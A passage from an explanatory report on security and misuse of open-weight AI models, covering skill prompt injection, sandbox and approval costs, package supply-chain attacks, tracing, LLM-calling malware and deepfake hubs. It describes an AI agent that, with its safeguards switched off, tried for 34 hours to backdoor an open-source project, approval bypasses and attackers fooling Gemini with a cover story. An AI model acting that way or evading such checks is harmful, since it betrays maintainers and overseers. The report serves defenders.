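In nearly every case, the attack worked because of how the wrapper ran commands, not because of the skill's own code. The wrapper used a shell, the program that interprets typed commands. A shell gives some characters a special meaning, so it can treat part of a city's name as another command and run it before the skill starts. The researchers then repeated the successful attacks with a tool that starts the program directly and passes it the city as plain text. The attacker's command ran with only 5% of the 200 skills. The model was the same in both tests, so this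 one change to the wrapper stopped about nine in ten of the attacks.

The agent used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and some of the planted text included an explicit instruction to copy the attacker's words unchanged. A current model would probably resist more often. But a wrapper that doesn't use a shell blocks this attack whether or not the model detects it.

### What the defences cost

OpenClaw's standard sandbox has no network connection, can't change the system's files and runs without administrator rights. This is safe, but it also prevents scripts inside the sandbox from downloading a document or looking up an address. Nvidia's OpenShell, another sandbox that works with OpenClaw, blocks all outgoing connections except those on a list. Nvidia warns that data could leave through any address on the list, and advises operators to approve unusual requests one at a time instead of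 adding them to the list permanently.

When OpenClaw's maintainers tightened the limits on which folders the agent could use, users objected, and Steinberger told GitHub that it was hard to balance convenience with safe defaults. He has acknowledged that some of the security work took features away from ordinary users to protect against threats most of them would never face. Nobody seems to have measured how many more tasks fail with the sandbox on, though that figure would help operators decide whether to use it.

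Least privilege means giving the agent only the access its task requires. The March blog post advises creating separate accounts for the agent, letting it read only what could leak without serious harm, and allowing only changes that someone can undo. These limits still help when the model has been fooled, whereas a sandbox may not, as the NemoClaw flaw showed. But setting up the accounts takes time, and an agent without access to the main inbox is less useful. For coding tasks, OpenClaw can use temporary cloud machines whose credentials expire after ten minutes.

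Approval prompts let a person check an agent's actions, but they demand that person's attention. If an agent took 200 actions in an eight-hour day and asked about each one, the person would have to answer about every two and a half minutes. Most people would soon stop reading the questions. The prompts can also fail technically. Trail of Bits reports bypassing human approval in three agent platforms. OpenClaw users can instead connect OpenAI's Codex, which has a component that checks each action automatically, but automatic checks can also be wrong.

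Registry scanning requires almost nothing of individual operators, but it creates work for the registry and for honest authors. In one month, ClawHub's team handled around 460 appeals from authors whose skills had wrongly been labelled suspicious. Sorting the warnings with an AI model doesn't solve the problem. When Li and colleagues gave a model the 848 warnings about authors' own code, it kept about 285 of the 315 real flaws but also about 190 false alarms. When given more code to read, it kept fewer false alarms but missed 115 real flaws. The researchers went back to checking all the warnings by hand, which took two people about two months of work in total.

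The surveying firm needs little of this machinery for the notice letter. The contractor can let the agent search the contracts and write a draft without asking for approval, but give it no tool for sending letters. The employee reads the draft, checks the sixty days against the contract and sends the letter. This takes a minute or two per letter, and an instruction hidden in a supplier's letter could at worst spoil a draft.

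## How flaws and malicious code spread through shared packages

The surveying firm's contractor wrote only a small part of the assistant's code. The rest came in packages, bundles of reusable code that Python developers usually download from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a free public registry. A package that a program relies on is called a dependency. Most packages have dependencies of their own, and the installer fetches those too.

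The total grows quickly. Suppose an application lists 12 packages, each of those needs five others, and each of the five needs three more:

12 + (12 × 5) + (12 × 5 × 3) = 252

Many packages share dependencies, which lowers the total, but real chains can be longer than this. AI applications need so many packages because they do many different jobs. An inference server, for example, has to read model files, split text into tokens, do arithmetic on GPUs and answer web requests, and its developers use existing packages for much of that. Each package usually runs with the same permissions as the application. The contractor would recognise a few of the packages by name and has probably never read the code of any of them.

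### Known flaws in AI projects

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*, examined the code of 52 open language models on GitHub. The code used 482 packages, 94 of which come with Python itself. A database of security flaws listed 890 flaws in these packages, 71% of them in three packages. Thirty-three of the 52 repositories had a file stating which versions of each package they accept, and 25 of those files allowed at least one version with a known flaw.

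Half of the flaws had existed for more than 56 months before anyone disclosed them, compared with 39 months in an earlier study of Python packages in general. Liu and colleagues suggest that AI packages get less scrutiny, but so many of the flaws were in three packages that the 56-month figure may mostly describe those three.

The study measured exposure, not successful attacks, and a project can include a flawed package without ever using the flawed part. The repositories date from 2021 on average, and developers often stop updating research code after publishing it, so the share of actively maintained servers with known flaws may be lower.

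Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, studied 295 GitHub security advisories (public notices about flaws) from January 2025 to January 2026 that mentioned language-model tools. All the coding errors were of known types. The most common included letting a user's text run as code or a command, and rebuilding objects from untrusted data, as pickle does. About a fifth of the advisories had no fix when the researchers collected them.

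They also sorted 100 of the advisories by hand, using a list of AI risks from the software-security nonprofit OWASP. Forty-four involved the supply chain, 20 involved software that gave a model too much power, and 18 involved prompt injection. Some advisories fell into more than one group. Not all 44 supply-chain cases involved tampering, since that group includes ordinary bugs in third-party tools. Developers can look for most of these flaws with existing methods, but the advisories don't record whether a model's output can trigger them.

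### A flaw inherited from PyTorch

A flaw in a package can affect every application that installs it. In 2025 the maintainers of PyTorch disclosed a critical flaw, CVE-2025-32434, in versions up to 2.5.1. It let a malicious model file run code even when the file was loaded in a way developers had believed was safe. An application that loaded other people's models this way was at risk even if its own code contained no mistakes.

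Those applications stayed vulnerable until their operators installed the fixed version of PyTorch. Some packages accept only certain versions of PyTorch, so an operator may have to wait for several other maintainers to update their packages first. Liu and colleagues found that fixes released after a flaw's disclosure took a median of 25 days, and projects that then updated took a median of 11 more. Only nine of the 52 repositories had accepted any security-related change.

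### One mistake in many inference servers

Developers also copy code from one project into another. The copied code doesn't appear in the list of dependencies, so updating the original package doesn't change the copy.

Large inference servers divide their work among several processes, sometimes on different machines, and many use the ZeroMQ library to pass messages between them. Its Python version has a function that can receive any Python object by using pickle, so a malicious message can run code on arrival, just as a malicious model file can when someone loads it. The risk is lower if only trusted processes can send messages, but some servers accepted messages over the network without checking the sender.

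Oligo Security noticed the problem in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024 and then found it in five other projects. It named the pattern ShadowMQ in a report that The Hacker News (2025) covered in November.

| Project | Response by the time of Oligo's report |
|---|---|
| Llama Stack (Meta) | Replaced pickle with a plain-text format, October 2024 |
| vLLM | Made a newer, safer engine the default, May 2025 |
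| TensorRT-LLM (Nvidia) | Added a check that the sender holds a secret key, May 2025 |
| Max Server (Modular) | Replaced pickle with a safer format, June 2025 |
| SGLang | Made an incomplete fix |
| Sarathi-Serve (Microsoft, for research) | No fix |

The evidence of copying is strongest for SGLang, where the vulnerable file begins with "Adapted from vLLM". Oligo also traced Max Server's code to vLLM and SGLang. Oligo did not name a copied file in Nvidia's server, so Nvidia's developers may have made the same mistake independently.

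Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet. However, it says only that some clearly belonged to inference servers, and ZeroMQ has many uses outside AI. Oligo also sells software for detecting such attacks.

Similar flaws kept appearing in 2026. Orca Security found that strangers could run code on SGLang servers if operators made either of two features reachable over the network. SGLang's maintainers had not responded by the time Orca published. In July, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14890* (2026) listed another flaw in SGLang, and OSV's *CVE-2026-63767* (2026) described one in KTransformers, which accepted messages on all of a machine's networks. VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* explains that LMDeploy checked each message's type only after pickle had rebuilt the message, when any malicious code would already have run.

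In October the problem surfaced in LMCache, an add-on that lets inference servers store and reuse key-value caches. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) warned that a stranger could run code if an operator set LMCache's multiprocess server to listen on an address that other machines could reach, and reported that no fix existed. OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), dated 16 October, lists versions from 0.3.9 up to but not including 0.5.6 as vulnerable, so 0.5.6 appears to contain a fix. These later flaws may also come from copied code, or different developers may have taken the same shortcut.

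### The malicious LiteLLM releases

An attacker who can publish under a trusted package's name can spread malicious code without finding a flaw in the package. On 24 March 2026, someone uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, 13 minutes apart. Most malicious skills reach only users who choose a new and unfamiliar upload, but a hijacked release also reaches people who already rely on the package.

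Dholakia and Jaffer believe the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran as part of its release process. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) also concludes that a compromised copy of Trivy exposed a key for uploading packages. According to Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026), attackers had compromised Trivy five days earlier. The stolen key let the attackers upload finished packages directly, so they didn't need to change LiteLLM's public source code.

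Both versions collected passwords, cloud keys and other credentials. In version 1.82.7, the malicious code ran when someone started the gateway. In 1.82.8, it ran whenever Python started, which could happen during installation. FutureSearch (2026), the company that first reported the release to PyPI, said the malware was discovered because a mistake by the attackers made it keep starting new copies of itself.

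Published accounts disagree on how long the packages were available. Dholakia and Jaffer put it at about 40 minutes. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* gives 46 minutes and 46,996 downloads, while PyPI gives two hours and 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI received its first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, when, by FutureSearch's account, PyPI had already blocked the packages. PyPI's timeline is probably more accurate, since PyPI did the blocking. LiteLLM told anyone who had installed the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC that day to check their systems, a period that covers all three accounts.

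PyPI used its figures to estimate how many installations automatically fetched the newest version. LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installations a minute, and the malicious versions had

119,000 / 152 minutes ≈ 783 a minute

or about 46% of the usual number.

The number of victims is harder to estimate. A commenter in the Python forum thread *liteLLM compromised?* noted that some downloads come from mirrors, computers that automatically copy everything on PyPI. A company's automated tests may also install the same package many times a day. Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI and Anthropic, confirmed it was "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The extortion group Lapsus$ said it had taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, but Mercor did not confirm this.

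Some victims may not have known that they used LiteLLM. FutureSearch counted 2,337 PyPI packages that depend on it directly, and 88% of them had version requirements that allowed the malicious versions. A developer who installed one of those packages while the malicious versions were available could have received the malware with it. Attackers can also use stolen keys to publish malicious versions of other packages. On 27 March the same campaign spread to Telnyx, a package for phone and messaging services.

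### Pinning and waiting

Operators can avoid a sudden bad release by telling the installer to use one exact version of a package, which is called pinning. A lock file pins every package, including indirect dependencies, and records each one's hash so that the installer rejects altered copies. LiteLLM's official Docker image was unaffected in March because its developers had pinned the packages inside it.

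A lock file protects only the installation it belongs to. Users of a published library get whatever dependency versions the library's own settings allow. Pinned versions also go out of date. Liu and colleagues found known flaws in 19.8% of exact pins, compared with 28.5% of looser version ranges. For example, the repository for the coding model StarCoder pinned Transformers and another package to versions with known flaws.

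Updating immediately and staying on an older version can both be unsafe. An operator who pinned LiteLLM to version 1.82.6, for example, avoided the malware in the releases that followed, but still had a permission flaw that LiteLLM fixed only after those releases, in 1.83.0.

PyPI also recommends a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore versions less than, say, three days old. This would have stopped both hijacked packages. PyPI blocked the Telnyx releases in under four hours. But a cooldown can delay urgent security fixes, so operators need a way to exempt them. It also doesn't help if nobody notices the malicious code within three days, which might have happened with LiteLLM if the attackers hadn't made a mistake.

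### Build provenance and bills of materials

Build provenance is a signed record of where a package came from. PyPI's version, Trusted Publishers, accepts uploads from a particular build system and gives it a short-lived key. PyPI can then publish a record linking the package to that build. The malicious LiteLLM code never appeared in the project's public source, and *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, on the Mozilla.ai blog, warns that this kind of mismatch between a package and its public source increases the risk to users.

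FutureSearch argues that Trusted Publishers, which LiteLLM has since adopted, would have prevented the attack. It would at least have made the attack harder, because the attackers relied on a long-lived key. However, someone who takes control of the build system can still produce a malicious package with a valid provenance record. Like a signature on a model, this record doesn't show that the contents are safe, and it protects only users who check it.

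A software bill of materials lists every component of a product, with its version and often its hash. On 24 March, an operator with such lists could have searched them for the two bad versions of LiteLLM instead of inspecting each machine. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, can also describe models and datasets. The surveying firm's list could include Flint, the exact weights file, any fine-tuned or quantized copy between the two, and the fine-tuning data. If someone later found a fault in that data, the contractor would know whether it affected the firm.

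A list of the packages in an application can miss copied code. SGLang's list might not have shown that one of its files came from vLLM, so a search for software with vLLM's flaw could have missed SGLang. Entries for models depend on what their developers disclose, and many people who upload models to Hugging Face don't record which model they started from or what data they trained it on. The list also doesn't show whether the application ever uses the flawed part of a package.

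### The maintainers' workload

When someone reports a flaw, a maintainer has to decide whether it is real and, if so, write a fix, check that the fix breaks nothing else and release a new version. OpenClaw received 1,309 security reports in under four months, or about 12 a day. Spending half an hour on each would take a maintainer six hours a day. More than half of the reports turned out to be invalid.

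AI tools make it easier to find flaws, as Wiz researchers showed when they used Claude Code to search LiteLLM. The same tools make it easier to write convincing reports about flaws that don't exist. In both cases, a person who knows the code usually has to check the results. Maintainers also have to watch for malicious contributions. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reported in August that an AI agent in a UK government cyber test, with its provider's cyber safeguards switched off, spent 34 hours trying to add malicious code to an unrelated project before the maintainer rejected the code.

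PyPI must monitor 700 to 800 new projects a day. Alpha-Omega, a fund for open-source security, supports two of PyPI's security specialist positions. PyPI also gives extra weight to reports from trusted researchers, and enough of these reports can automatically block a package, as happened with Telnyx.

Some projects now get outside help finding and fixing flaws. A joint programme run by Trail of Bits and OpenAI, which audited OpenClaw, does some of the checking for maintainers. LiteLLM brought in Google's Mandiant team to investigate the March attack. Foundations, which have some legal duties of their own in the EU, can also share security staff among several projects.

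Less popular packages may need this help more. In Liu and colleagues' data, projects with fixed flaws had a median of about 63,000 GitHub stars, compared with about 13,000 for those with unfixed flaws. Even for popular projects, an audit covers only the code that exists at the time, and vLLM's maintainers accept more than a thousand changes a month.

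## Who can see how an open model is being used

Whether anyone notices that a model is helping with fraud or hacking depends largely on whose computer it runs on. Use of an open-weight model can be about as visible as use of a closed one if a hosting company runs it, but if someone runs the same model on a home computer, they may be the only person who can see how it is used.

| | Closed provider's API | Open model at a hosting company | Open model on a rented GPU | Open model on a home computer |
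|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Customer and provider | Customer and host | Operator; the cloud company doesn't normally look inside the machine | Operator |
| Tool calls | Customer; provider sees each call and any result sent back to the model | Customer; host sees the same | Operator | Operator |
| Identity | Provider has account and payment details | Host has account and payment details | Cloud company has account and payment details | Internet company knows the subscriber, but not that a model is running |
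| Volume | Provider counts tokens | Host counts tokens | Cloud company sees hours and network traffic, not tokens | Operator |
| Who can stop it | Provider | Host, but the customer can take the same weights elsewhere | Cloud company, by switching off the machine | Operator, or police who seize the computer |

The table shows what each party could see, but some providers promise customers not to keep or read their requests. The model's developer sees none of this traffic unless it also hosts the model. Other companies may see an agent's actions. For example, if an agent on a home computer sends an email, the email company handles the message but probably can't tell that a model wrote it.

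Account details can also point to the wrong person. The fraudulent cloud bills that Google Threat Intelligence Group described went to people whose credentials had been stolen. SentinelLABS warns that criminals can send traffic through an open server on a home connection, so it seems to come from an ordinary household.

### What a closed provider can notice

The provider of a closed model can connect requests that each look harmless on their own. When Anthropic analyzed misuse of its Claude models, it scored each actor from 0 to 100 using activity in its chat service, coding tool and API. The score combined the threat the actor posed, how much the model contributed, and the observed or possible harm.

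Attackers who use a hosted model can also reveal details of their operations to the company running it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes an Iranian state-backed group that asked Gemini for help with a script. The script contained the address of the group's control server and an encryption key, and these details helped Google disrupt the group's wider campaign. If the group had used an open model on its own machine, Google would not have received the script.

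### What the software records

Operators of open models have to collect this kind of evidence themselves. Most inference servers produce metrics, running totals used to keep the service fast. vLLM's include the number of requests in progress, the tokens processed and the share of the key-value cache in use. A burst of activity at three in the morning might alert the surveying firm's contractor to an intruder, but the metrics don't include the text of prompts or responses.

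vLLM's ordinary log records the address each request came from and whether it succeeded. Current versions leave out the prompt unless the operator turns on more detailed logging. By default, Ollama's log records each request's time, address and path, but not the prompt. The gateway's log can link a request to an employee's key. If nobody turned on detailed logging before an incident, the contractor can't recover the prompts.

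Some tools also send usage data to their maintainers. According to vLLM's *Usage Stats Collection*, the server sends anonymous data by default, and operators can opt out with one setting. The sample record includes a random identifier, the cloud company, the type and number of GPUs, the vLLM version, the quantization setting and the model's architecture. It doesn't include prompts, answers or the model's name, so a copy fine-tuned to stop refusing would look the same as the original.

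Other projects collect similarly little. Hugging Face's *Usage Stats Collection* explains that the fine-tuning library TRL sends one message each time a user sets up a training program, to show maintainers which methods, architectures and hardware people use. According to Hugging Face's *Collection of Usage Statistics*, the inference server Text Generation Inference reports when it starts and stops and sends a signal every 15 minutes in between, but only if it runs in Docker. Maintainers can use such data to decide which hardware to support, but not to detect fraud.

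### One agent task as a trace

An agent may call a model and several tools before it answers, so separate logs are hard to piece together. A trace links the steps of one task. Each step is a span, with a start time, an end time and a set of fields. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, defines standard names for these fields.

This simplified trace shows the surveying firm's agent looking up the laboratory's notice period. The values are invented, but the field names come from OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* and *LLM call examples*.

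```
invoke_agent contract_assistant              1.2 s
    gen_ai.agent.name               contract_assistant
    gen_ai.conversation.id          conv_0831

    chat flint                               0.4 s
        gen_ai.provider.name            openai
        gen_ai.request.model            flint
        server.address                  10.0.0.5
        gen_ai.usage.input_tokens       900
        gen_ai.usage.output_tokens      25
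        gen_ai.response.finish_reasons  tool_calls

    execute_tool find_contract               0.1 s
        gen_ai.tool.name                find_contract
        gen_ai.tool.call.id             call_17

    chat flint                               0.6 s
        gen_ai.provider.name            openai
        gen_ai.request.model            flint
        server.address                  10.0.0.5
        gen_ai.usage.input_tokens       3400
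        gen_ai.usage.output_tokens      40
        gen_ai.response.finish_reasons  stop
```

The model called a tool, the wrapper ran it, and the model answered. The second request was 2,500 tokens longer than the first. The tool call accounts for about 25 of those, so the tool must have returned roughly 2,475 tokens of text. The trace doesn't show which contract the text came from or who asked the question. To identify the employee, the contractor would have to record names in the trace or match the conversation number to another log.

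The provider field is misleading. The server address shows that the request stayed on the office network, so nothing went to OpenAI. Flint's server uses OpenAI's request format, and the recording software may identify the provider from that.

The trace leaves out prompts, answers and system instructions because OpenTelemetry's conventions make recording them optional. OpenTelemetry warns that messages are likely to contain personal data. If the contractor turned on recording, the trace would show the question, the supplier's name and the contract text, and the firm would have another copy of its confidential files to protect.

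Even a full trace can miss text that the chat template adds, because the application usually records a message before the server applies the template. Such a trace would not include the sentence that researchers hid in NemoClaw's template. The token count might reveal it, because the server counts the tokens in the finished prompt.

The conventions are also unfinished. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that they moved to their own repository in June and still had no official release on 21 August. Older tools may keep using earlier field names, so two programs can describe the same step differently.

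### Operators see more, outsiders see less

An operator who makes the effort can inspect an open model far more closely than a customer can inspect a closed one. The contractor can save the exact string that reached Flint, the probability of each token and the values the model computed internally, then run the task again on the same weights. A closed provider's customer sees the request and the answer, but usually not the provider's filters, added instructions or changes to the model.

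Outsiders can see little of how the model is used. Flint's developer can see how often people download it from a hub, but not what they do with it. Authorities receive no regular information. Casper and colleagues point out that this lack of information makes it hard to study the risks of open models, weigh them against the benefits or decide where to intervene.

Developers could learn more before releasing a model's weights by first offering it only through their own API and watching how people use it. They would lose this view once they published the weights. Casper and colleagues examined technical reports on popular open models and found none that mentions staged release for safety, though the developers may have done it without saying so.

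### Malware that calls open models

Much of the public evidence of misuse comes from its effects. For example, Casper and colleagues cite research that found that modified open-weight image models were the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse images. Investigators also sometimes recover malware that contains the name of the model it uses.

In 2025, the Russian military hacking group APT28 used malware called PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine. The program was disguised as an image generator. In the background, it prompted Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct for Windows commands that would collect documents and details of the computer. It ran the commands unchecked and sent the results to the attackers. Google Threat Intelligence Group said this was the first time it had seen malware query a language model in a live operation.

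APT28's PROMPTSTEAL malware queried Qwen through Hugging Face's API, probably with stolen access tokens, rather than running the model on the victim's computer. Hugging Face could therefore have seen its requests for commands, but the account details would probably have led to another victim, and an administrator might have had ordinary reasons to ask for similar commands. If APT28 had run Qwen on its own server, no outside host would have received the requests.

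Billy Leonard of Google told Axios (*AI-powered malware is here*, 2025) that his team was closely watching this reliance on an open model, and contrasted it with Gemini. Google had more control over PROMPTFLUX, experimental malware that called Gemini to rewrite its own code. It disabled the associated accounts and other resources, and used what it learned to strengthen its filters and the model.

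PROMPTLOCK is ransomware that uses a language model to write scripts for searching, copying and encrypting files as it runs. Google Threat Intelligence Group identifies it as a proof of concept, though it is sometimes counted as another attack. It shows that the method can work but is not evidence that criminals have used it. PROMPTSTEAL is the only one of the five malware families in Google's 2025 list that Google describes as calling a named open-weight model.

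*The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) describes CLOSEDQUORUM, a malicious Windows program that Cisco's security team Talos found in 2026. AI models direct it in place of a human operator. It consults DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini before choosing its next action, and it can continue if it loses one of them, according to TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026). A single provider therefore couldn't stop it by closing an account.

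However, Decipher's *Researchers Find Windows Malware With Autonomous C2 Functionality* (2026) notes that nobody has confirmed the malware's use in an attack. Talos found it through CAIRN, a set of tools for finding and tracking malware with built-in AI. As Fetterman explains in *Introducing CAIRN* (2026), Talos released the tools to other researchers in September.

### Why the known cases are an undercount

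Malware written with a model's help may contain no sign of it, unlike malware that calls a model while it runs, which has to contain instructions for doing so. Analysts first thought that a malware program called VoidLink was the work of a coordinated team. According to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January February 2026* (2026), they discovered that AI had helped write it through a security mistake by its creator, not by analysing the malware.

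Investigators also find records on attackers' computers. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, analysed prompt logs that Talos collected from attackers' machines running tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The analysis covered cloud-based AI, so it can't show how often attackers use local models. Open servers and researchers' decoys have exposed some hacking agents, but only those whose operators used somebody else's machine.

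People can rarely tell which model produced a phishing email or a piece of code. Some developers can add a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, to a model's output. But Casper and colleagues note that users can switch off watermarks added by the software that picks each token. Watermarks built into the weights last longer, though fine-tuning, quantization or merging can make them undetectable. Researchers can also compare two sets of weights to see whether one model was derived from the other, but they need the attacker's weights.

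The result is a bias in any comparison between open and closed models. The number of known cases is roughly

known cases = actual cases × share that someone discovers

Suppose 1,000 criminals use closed models and another 1,000 run open models on their own machines. If providers notice 30% of the first group and investigators discover 2% of the second, public reports will contain 300 closed-model cases and 20 open-model ones. Nobody knows the real percentages, but Google's evidence has this kind of imbalance. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on what Google can see of Gemini's use, as well as on incident response and the group's own research. Google can't see in the same way how a model is used on somebody else's computer.

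Misuse of open models could be undercounted and still be uncommon. In early 2026, Check Point Research found that attackers' use of self-hosted models was growing but still limited, partly because local models performed worse. Some criminal services sold as independent models also rely on commercial APIs, as Google found with Xanthorox.

Open models have improved since then, and Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* describes more individual attackers running automated tools locally. Flashpoint also says these attackers rely less on public underground networks, so researchers who monitor those networks will probably see less of them. Check Point and Flashpoint both sell security services.

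### Proposals for wider visibility

Companies that rent out GPUs could check who their customers are, as banks do. Casper and colleagues list these "know your customer" checks among the ways to manage the risks of open models, though their review covers only technical methods. The checks would make the identity row of the table more reliable for rented machines. They would give police a name once other evidence pointed to a machine, but would not show the cloud company any prompts.

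The main difficulty is deciding whom to check. A fine-tuning attack may need only two GPUs, so a rule limited to very large rentals would miss it. A rule that covered rentals of two GPUs would apply to students, small businesses and many researchers. They would have to hand over identity documents that could later be stolen, and small cloud companies would have to pay for the checks. Criminals can also evade the checks with stolen accounts or false documents. Google Threat Intelligence Group found underground advertisements for image-generation tools that could help people get past identity checks.

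Incident reporting would collect evidence that is now scattered among hosts, security companies and victims. A useful report would include the model and version, how the incident was discovered and what harm followed. It could also include the sequence of tool calls without the messages, which would reveal much less about innocent users. Reports would also need shared identifiers. Google calls one piece of malware PROMPTSTEAL and Ukraine's cyber-emergency team calls it LAMEHUG, so a database might otherwise count it twice.

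A reporting system can only collect what people notice and are willing to disclose. The owner of an open Ollama server may never learn that someone else used it, and a company may keep quiet to protect its reputation. Investigating reports also takes staff, as OpenClaw's maintainers found.

Hosts could also share signs of abuse, such as stolen keys, payment details linked to fraud or the fixed prompts in known malware. This would help against an attacker who moves the same model from one host to another, or against a program like CLOSEDQUORUM that uses several services. Hosts could exchange hashes of prompts instead of the text to limit what they reveal, but changing one word in a prompt would prevent an exact match.

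Sharing more of the text would catch more variations but would also expose customers' work to other companies. It could also spread mistakes. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes attackers who told Gemini they were in a hacking competition, and notes that the same questions would be harmless from a real participant. If one host wrongly labelled a student an attacker, the student could lose access at the other hosts too.

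None of these measures lets outsiders see how a model on a home computer is being used. A government could require the software to report its use, but anyone can remove that function from open-source code. Honest users would also lose much of the privacy that led them to run a model at home. Investigators would still have to start from the victim's computer or the criminal's messages and payments. If that evidence led to a suspect's computer, police could seize it, but they might find the model without any record of what its owner had asked.

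## Limiting misuse when no single provider is in control

Someone who has a model on a home computer can ignore every safeguard. But that person had to get the model from somewhere, and may also need a host to run it, an application to use it in or an audience for the results. Each supplier can set conditions.

| Point of control | Who acts | What it can stop | How people get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
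| Release | The model's developer | Anyone outside a chosen group getting the weights | They use another developer's model |
| Hub | Hugging Face, Civitai and others | Easy downloads of models made for abuse | They upload to another hub or hide the purpose |
| Hosting | Companies that run models for customers | Use by people without suitable hardware | They switch hosts or rent a bare GPU |
| Application | The operator | Harmful requests from the application's users | Users disguise requests, or the operator leaves the filter out |
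| Spread of output | Forums, social networks, app stores | Large audiences | They move to sites with looser rules |

### The release decision

Only a model's developer can make a decision that covers every copy, and only before publishing the model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), by researchers at a Brussels think tank, proposes that developers release weights only when they have credible evidence that the risks are manageable. It found no common standard for that decision, so one company may hold back a model that another would publish with little testing.

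Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. A green model is acceptable even after someone has removed its safeguards, so the developer can publish the weights. A yellow model needs a restricted or gradual release, and a red model is not released. To choose a zone, the developer considers where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what they could get it to do, and how well society could withstand the harm. Tse and colleagues don't quantify these factors, so two developers could put the same model in different zones.

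Z.AI, which helped write the framework, released GLM-5.3 gradually in 2026 because the model could have both beneficial and harmful uses. Vetted security partners tested it first. The company then widened access and opened an API, and it published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. A gradual release gives defenders time to find flaws in their own systems, but this head start ends when the weights are published.

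### Deepfake models and the hubs' rules

The clearest evidence of harm from open tools comes from image models. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) searched Civitai, a hub for image models, for everything tagged "Celebrity" up to December 2024 and found 34,439 models with 14.9 million downloads. Nearly all of the models were for making realistic pictures of a real person, and at least one of these people had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. About 80% of the models were LoRA adapters, which can be trained on as few as 20 photos in about 15 minutes on a GPU with 24 GB of memory.

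The researchers also examined 2,083 deepfake models from Civitai and Hugging Face by hand, and 96% of them depicted women. The share of models intended for sexual images is uncertain, because the researchers didn't generate any images, for ethical reasons, and nobody can count the images people make at home. Only 14.5% of the Civitai models had the tag "sexy", but uploaders had a reason to avoid it.

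Civitai's rules prohibited sexual images of real people on the site but not models of people who hadn't consented, so an uploader could comply by showing only harmless sample pictures. Hugging Face prohibited content published without the consent of the people shown, but seemed to act mainly on complaints. Civitai was stricter about child abuse material. It said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models for making such images, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models on the site for making realistic images of minors.

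Payment companies then forced a broader change. In spring 2025, Civitai banned several kinds of sexual content and stopped people from earning money from likenesses of real people, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. It still lost its card processor in May, 404 Media reported in *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. That month it also banned all models of real people, citing the payment companies and new laws. Its competitor Tensor.Art restricted pornographic and celebrity models under similar pressure (404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*).

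Civitai users organised to save the banned models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that they uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found a brief rise in the sharing of such tools on the message board 4chan about two months after the ban. Still, 5,000 is only about 15% of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted, so the ban probably made most of these models harder to find, even if private copies survive.

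By the end of May 2026, *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) had found 23,947 image models on eight hubs whose descriptions advertised a use that at least one major hub prohibits or restricts. This definition is broad. About three quarters of the models were for sexual content, much of it legal in many countries, and 38% involved copyrighted characters or similar material. But 935 were for likenesses of real people, and 1,105 advertised sexual content involving minors. An AI classifier sorted the models by their descriptions, and about 12% of its labels in a test were wrong. The 935 can't be compared with the earlier 34,439, because the researchers searched with a short list of keywords instead of collecting everything under one tag.

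They also found 997 models that Civitai had removed but that were still available through CivArchive, a site that lists copies of models and publishes no content rules. Many of the copies are on Hugging Face, where 424 accounts had uploaded them. About 80% of the repositories these accounts used had a blank description or none, so visitors are less likely to notice and report them.

The small number of accounts should make enforcement easier. Hubs could also share hashes of models they have removed, as Wang and colleagues recommend. A hash would no longer match if the weights changed at all, but archives mostly keep exact copies. Two of the Hugging Face repositories contained the same 9,982 files.

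### Hosting companies

A customer who uses a host doesn't need a GPU or any technical skill. In the catalogues of two hosts, Wang and colleagues found 3,930 entries for the models they had identified, nearly all at Runware. They don't know how often customers use these models, and they didn't test whether the hosts block harmful requests.

A host can check a model before listing it, and can filter every request and image even if the model's developer supplied no filter. Customers it turns away can still run the same model on a rented GPU, but this takes more effort, so a host's filter probably stops casual users more often than determined ones.

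### How a guard model works

Inside an application, the usual filter is a guard model. Suppose the surveying firm puts an assistant on its website for customers, and the contractor adds gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight guard model that OpenAI released in October 2025. A check then has five steps.

1. The contractor writes a policy that defines what to allow. It might prohibit help with forging a survey report but allow questions about how to spot a forgery.
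2. The application sends the guard this policy and the text to check. The text can be the customer's message, the assistant's answer or both.
3. The guard classifies the text. gpt-oss-safeguard reasons through the policy and then gives a label. Meta's Llama Guard works mainly from a list of hazards it learned in training, and its standard list has no entry for forged surveys.
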